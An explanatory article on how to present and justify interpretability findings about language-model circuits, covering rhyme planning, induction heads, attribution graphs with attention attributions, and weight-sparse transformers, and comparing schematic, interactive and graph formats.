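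- In a random sample of 25 other poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end in that word 70% of the time. (One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "hare".)

"Plans" fairly describes what the model does in this couplet, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder had no features for the other words or the model doesn't always plan. The couplet's ending also wasn't settled at the line break. Among 500 lines sampled without any intervention, 34% ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". It is more accurate to write that the model had several endings available than that it had decided on "rabbit".

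Anthropic told the public that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". The paper qualifies this with "often" and puts its figure of one half in a footnote, which most readers of the public version won't see.

Each step up to "plans" needs more evidence:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "'Rabbit' features are active at the line break." | A measurement of their activity |
| "These features promote 'rabbit'." | A positive path in the graph |
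| "These features affect the last word." | An intervention in the original model |
| "The model plans the line." | Interventions that change both the last word and the words before it |

#### Two conditions for planning

The last row of this table follows a definition by Hanna and Ameisen in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They use "latent planning" for planning that a model doesn't write out. A model does this only if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

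1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
2. **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Predicting a future word from the model's activity is not enough to show that the model is planning. If a model always counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could easily predict its later outputs, but no planning would be involved. Forward planning, where an early representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, isn't enough on its own either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" in between whether or not it had that representation.

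Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One simple task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' errors.

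The result was different for rhyming couplets, where the larger models showed forward planning. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme, these models used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. That is a high rate given that even the largest model normally rhymed only about 60% of couplets.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines written with and without this steering and removed the last word of each. If the wording of the steered lines had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more easily at the end of those lines. It did about equally well on both, even though the steering had changed the words in the middle. The graphs suggest this is because the Qwen-3 models usually retrieve the first line's rhyme only near the end of the second.

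Models that plan ahead and models that don't can both write rhyming couplets, so a writer can't tell from the poems alone whether to say that a model "plans". Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of backward planning for short phrases, such as "in the night", but even their largest model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

#### Information that a model has but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied the line break in three model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the start of the second line. This result alone doesn't show that all three models plan the rhyme at the line break.

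Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Up to 63% of second lines switched to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did change the rhymes in these two models, so they kept relying on that word and made little or no use of the information at the line break.

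The 63% is a rough estimate from five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The experiment also measured only the final rhyme, so it shows that Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the line break to choose its rhyme, but not that the model prepares the rest of the line for a particular word. It is accurate to write that all three models "encode the rhyme" and that Gemma-3-27B "uses it at the line break", but these results don't justify writing that any of them "plans the line" in the stricter sense.

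### Separating observation, test and inference

A walkthrough becomes easier to check if it first describes the graph, then the experiments in the original model, and only then what the authors conclude. For the Dallas prompt, such a paragraph could read:

> In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. The Texas features and features for naming a capital together promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from the Dallas features to features for saying "Austin". The diagram leaves out features with routine roles, and the share of the graph's total influence that it shows is unknown. In Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, setting the Texas features to −2× and adding California features at 2× changed the answer from "Austin" (98%) to "Sacramento" (97%). The researchers chose the feature groups before this test. These results suggest that the model uses a Texas step on this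 prompt, but they don't show how often it answers similar questions the same way. No reported test isolated the direct edge, so how much it contributes is also unknown.

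## Choosing a format: one mechanism presented in three ways

Most published circuits appear in only one format, which makes it hard to tell how much the format affects the explanation. Induction, the mechanism that lets a language model continue a repeated sequence, is an exception. Researchers have presented it in a schematic of attention heads, in interactive figures and in attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues use this example:

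> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally".

### A schematic of two heads

The textbook explanation needs only two attention heads:

1. At the first "Sally", a previous token head attends to "Aunt" and records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head has a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt", so it attends to "Sally".
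3. The induction head copies "Sally", which raises the logit of that word.

A schematic of this fits in a few lines. Its most important arrow runs from the previous token head to the *key* of the induction head, because it explains why the induction head attends to "Sally" and not to some other word. (The induction heads in the indirect object identification circuit start the same way but pass on a position instead of a word.)

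The schematic also gives readers a general rule that they can apply to untested sentences: after A, B and another A, predict B. But the rule is too simple for a large model. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied the "Aunt Sally" sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The schematic shows only an exact match on the word "Aunt", but the heads that attended to "Sally" in Haiku seemed to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. The heads that carried "Aunt" to "Sally" mainly matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

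### Many texts in an interactive figure

Readers can look for such exceptions in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an interactive tool for studying attention heads. They pick a head from a scatter plot, open texts on which it is active, and hover over a token to see where the head attends from that token. The plot's axes can include an induction score, which measures how much attention a head gives to the token that the exact-match rule would select.

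In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often follow this rule literally, while heads in middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. Other heads match translations, opposites, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score does not detect these looser matches because it compares only tokens.

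Attention patterns can also be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at "a", but a reader who didn't know that could mistake the attention for noise. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. Readers could not work this out from the words and attention alone, so HeadVis also shows the features at each position.

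### What frozen attention leaves out

The March 2025 attribution graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt has edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output "Sally". This means the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as "a kind of regression", since older methods had already explained why the attention head attends to that word.

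An invented example shows how the explanation gets lost. Suppose an induction head at the second "Aunt" can attend only to "Sally" or "sad". The head gives each position a score, and a softmax converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With scores of 2.2 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.9 and 0.1, because e^2.2 is about 9 and e^0 is 1. If full attention to "Sally" would add 10 to the input of "say Sally", the edge has a weight of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

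Suppose the first sentence had "Cousin Sally" instead. Without a match on "Aunt", both scores are 0, both weights are 0.5, and the edge shrinks to 5. The first "Aunt" therefore accounts for 4 of the original 9 units. But the graph treats the weight of 0.9 as a constant, so "Aunt" gets no edge for this effect, and the graph shows what the head moved without showing why it attended there.

#### A multiple-choice question

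With induction, readers can fill the gap from earlier research, but this is much harder when nobody knows the mechanism. In the multiple-choice question from the first section, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to pick the year World War II ended from three options, and the graph traces its answer, "B" (1945), only to the text around that option.

Ameisen and colleagues then searched by hand and found three features that are active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the researchers could only guess how attention used them. A graph completeness score wouldn't have revealed this gap to readers, because it doesn't count frozen attention as an error.

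### Putting attention back into the graph

Kamath and colleagues' July 2025 method adds information about why a head attends to a position and which heads carry each edge.

A head's attention score depends on the residual stream both where the head is working (the query side) and where it might attend (the key side). If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

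score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here qᵢ is the activity of a query-side feature, kⱼ is the activity of a key-side feature, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two. Each pair is called a QK attribution.

Kamath and colleagues show why one arrow can't always replace these pairs. They changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two separate matches drew attention to "Sue". These invented numbers illustrate the pattern:

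| Query feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

The total is 5, but an arrow labelled 5 would not show that the head matches both a particular word and a general category. Kamath and colleagues also found several other matches, and they describe even the two-match account as a great simplification.

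To test the explanation for "Aunt Sally", the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these features affected the attention of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts instead. Changing the output this way required intervening on about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When the attention of all other heads was held fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

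#### Which head carries an edge

The second addition, head loadings, divides the attention part of each edge among the heads that carry it. This matters for a question such as whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if "yellow" is changed to "red". The original kind of graph shows "banana" features leading to features for a plausible property when the answer is "Yes" and for a mismatch when it is "No", but doesn't make clear why.

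One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph that combines all the heads into one edge doesn't show this mechanism.

#### What the method recovers on the multiple-choice question

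The attention heads that led the model to answer "B" attended to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and they report that the results supported the mechanism. But error nodes still hid much of how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

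Luger and colleagues later examined one of these answer selection heads on ordinary text and found that none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped to classify sentiment and to follow a dialogue between two speakers. Their best guess is that it finds whatever content the model is about to repeat, though they aren't fully convinced. The label "answer selection head" is therefore fair on a graph for one prompt but would be misleading in a general catalogue of heads.

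#### How much the method adds

All this makes the graph considerably harder to read. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 possible feature pairs, and every edge between positions may involve several heads. The interface ranks the pairs by size, so readers usually need only the first few. But the ranking doesn't explain why a head *didn't* attend somewhere else, which matters because positions compete for attention. Researchers have to look for the effects of this competition by hand.

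The method also needs different nodes, because the number of routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With ten heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, three layers allow 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 routes, not counting those through other token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one head at a time.

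This gives up the short paths that cross-layer transcoders provide, and effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question. But short paths can misrepresent the circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that cross-layer transcoders can turn a circuit with many steps into a sum of single steps.

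### A second comparison: choosing a later year

Induction depends mostly on attention, so the original attribution graphs are less suited to showing it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines a task that suits them better because it relies heavily on MLP layers. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number greater than 11.

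Hanna, Liu and Variengien explained this behaviour in 2023. They combined results from many prompts and found MLP neurons that together make years after the start year more likely and earlier years less likely. Goodfire instead trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt alone. It selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely outputs, then ran about 100 prompts with different start years to see which end years each feature promoted.

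Many of the most influential features did favour later years, which agrees with the earlier account. Individually, though, they often behaved quite differently from the neurons:

| Start years with an effect | End years the feature promotes | Match with the earlier account |
|---|---|---|
| All, with little difference between them | Mostly above 60 | Favours late years but ignores the start |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Similar, but over a narrow range |
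| 11 only | Around 11 | Looks more like a lookup table |
| Below 27 | Small numbers | Opposite |
| Odd years | Even numbers | No equivalent |

The feature in the first row promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790. The even-number feature is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might remove irrelevant features and bring the circuit closer to the original. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the narrow features partly to how transcoders learn to use few features at a time. If either is right, some of the disagreement comes from the method. Goodfire also picked its examples by hand and didn't test them with interventions. Its results therefore show that circuit tracing finds relevant features, but they don't show which account describes GPT-2 better.

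Goodfire presented each feature as a heatmap, with start years on one axis and end years on the other, and didn't group features into supernodes. This was a good choice because the heatmap in the first row shows that the feature's effect on the output hardly depends on the start year, although example texts suggested that the feature responds to the later of two dates. Grouping features into a box labelled "greater than" would have hidden this.

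### The formats side by side

| | Head schematic | Interactive article | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attention head | Neuron or attention head | Learned feature, often in a supernode |
| Scope | One task, usually with template sentences | Weights for all inputs, or activity on many examples | One prompt |
| Leaves out | MLP layers, effect sizes, differences within a class | Weak connections, features spread over several neurons | Reasons for attention (unless added), inactive features, reconstruction errors |
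| Readers can inspect | Only what the authors drew | Units and examples that the authors didn't discuss | Features and edges that survived pruning |
| Usual test | Knockouts and path patching | Test images or texts, edited or hand-built networks | Changing groups of features in the original model |
| Cost to make | Cheap to draw, but the experiments take work | Design and programming for each article | An expensive replacement model, then hours of reading per graph |

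These are typical cases. A schematic could include MLP layers, for example, and an attribution graph can be part of an interactive article.

Each interactive article also needs new design work, while a replacement model takes a lot of resources to build once and can then be used for any number of prompts. Storing the activity of every layer of Llama 1B for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, although most researchers use a smaller store that they keep refilling.

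#### Teaching a mechanism

A schematic that works through one sentence is the best place to start, because readers can follow every step and apply the rule themselves. They should then see a case the rule doesn't cover, such as "aunt" matching "uncle". An interactive figure is useful for showing such cases if it opens on a few well-chosen texts instead of a catalogue of every head.

One diagram may not be enough for beginners. A reader of *Induction Heads Illustrated*, a step-by-step visual walkthrough, had seen the usual single diagram but needed the longer version to understand how the heads work together. This is only one comment, but adding a few intermediate drawings takes little work. A static version also helps readers on phones, where Goodfire's interactive graph, for instance, doesn't open.

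#### Supporting a claim

The format should match the scope of the claim. An attribution graph with interventions can support the claim that a model used a certain step on one prompt. A claim about a whole task needs knockouts on many prompts, including some with different wording, and a schematic is a good way to summarise the results. A claim about what a head does in general needs a broad sample of texts, as the case of the answer selection head shows.

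A graph with frozen attention is the wrong evidence for a claim that depends on where a model attends. For such a claim, authors can add QK attributions or test the attention heads directly. Using two formats is often worthwhile, because authors can use a graph to find a possible mechanism, then describe it in a schematic and test it on other prompts.

#### Letting others audit the work

Besides a clickable version of the figure, outside researchers need the model or access to it, the graph before pruning, the data behind each label, and a way to enter their own inputs. If the authors can't release the model, the next best option is to repeat the analysis on an open one.

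HeadVis shows why custom inputs matter. Luger and colleagues noticed that one head attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only non-European country in a list. They then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The public version of the tool doesn't accept custom text, so readers can browse examples but can't use it to repeat this test.

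### Changing the model so that its circuit fits on the page

All three formats are ways to simplify a model that nobody designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead, training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so there were few connections to draw for each neuron.

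In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the paper's figure shows all of them with their weights. A node here is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a read from or write to one channel of the residual stream. The circuit works in two steps:

1. An MLP layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that tells single marks from double ones.
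2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

This resembles induction because a head finds an earlier token and copies something from it. The figure also shows why the head attends there, which the March 2025 graphs couldn't show.

#### How complete the small circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted code about equally well. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. To test whether a circuit was sufficient, they fixed every node outside it at its average value and checked that the remaining nodes could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance dropped sharply.

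They interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these tasks because they looked simple, and even here the circuits' main parts had many connections that the explanation didn't use:

| Task | Size of the circuit as described | All edges of its main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Counting nested brackets | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283 |
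| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

Simplifying the bracket circuit also left out components with another 1,217 edges. "Complete" therefore means complete for one task, and the same parts may do other things elsewhere.

The bracket circuit passed an especially convincing test. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. Few circuit diagrams have led to such a specific prediction about new inputs. The full, unpruned model made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

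#### When a small circuit is the wrong one

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning method could also find circuits that the original model didn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.

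One pruned circuit for the real task attended equally to every token, although the original model attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. A drawing of it would be small and readable, but it would misrepresent how the model finds the name.

In a simplified version of indirect object identification, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many pruning runs produced circuits that used this rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must have used a better method.

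Drori mostly replaced missing activity with zeros rather than averages, and suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. But with averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori's results challenge the pruning method, not sparse training or the bracket prediction, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet stricter standards of faithfulness.

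#### The price of a readable model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at prediction. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

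Pruning an ordinary model after training would take much less compute, but it may not simplify the model's circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a vision transformer and found that its weights formed clearer groups, but the circuits for recognising each class were no smaller and shared just as many parts.

Gao and colleagues are also trying to link a sparse model to an existing dense one using trained "bridges", which translate activity between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. If this works for larger models, authors could draw the sparse circuit and test it in the model that people use. For now, sparse models are best suited to teaching and studying simple mechanisms.

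### Evidence from readers

No published study appears to have given readers the same circuit in different formats and measured what they understood. The advice above is therefore based on what each format contains, not on how well people use it. Researchers have run user studies on related kinds of figures, and some of those study designs would work for circuits.

*Net2Vis* (2019) tested two styles of diagram for the architecture of image-recognition networks. Sixteen beginners, who had just finished a one-week deep learning course, saw nine architectures in both styles and answered factual questions, such as how many convolutional layers a network had. They could also answer that the diagram didn't contain the information. A study of circuit figures should offer this option too, because readers need to notice what a figure leaves out.

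*Does This Have a Particular Meaning?* (2024) is more relevant to the choice between static and interactive formats. It compared written explanations, static cheat sheets and an interactive tool for learning to read diagrams of networks, such as social networks. In the qualitative part, every participant tried all three, starting with the text because nobody could forget the pictures after seeing them. This meant that people had already practised by the time they reached the other formats. A study of circuits could avoid this problem by giving each group of readers only one format.

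*NeuroViz* (2026) compared an interactive tool for teaching how neural networks learn with six others, and asked people about usability, mental effort and trust. Trust alone would be a poor measure for circuits, because a neat diagram can inspire confidence even when it is wrong. A better test would give each reader one of the three explanations of induction and ask them to predict what the model will do after "Uncle" instead of "Aunt", or after a text that mentions two different aunts. It would also give some readers a diagram with a deliberate error, such as a missing previous-token head, to see whether the format helps them find it.
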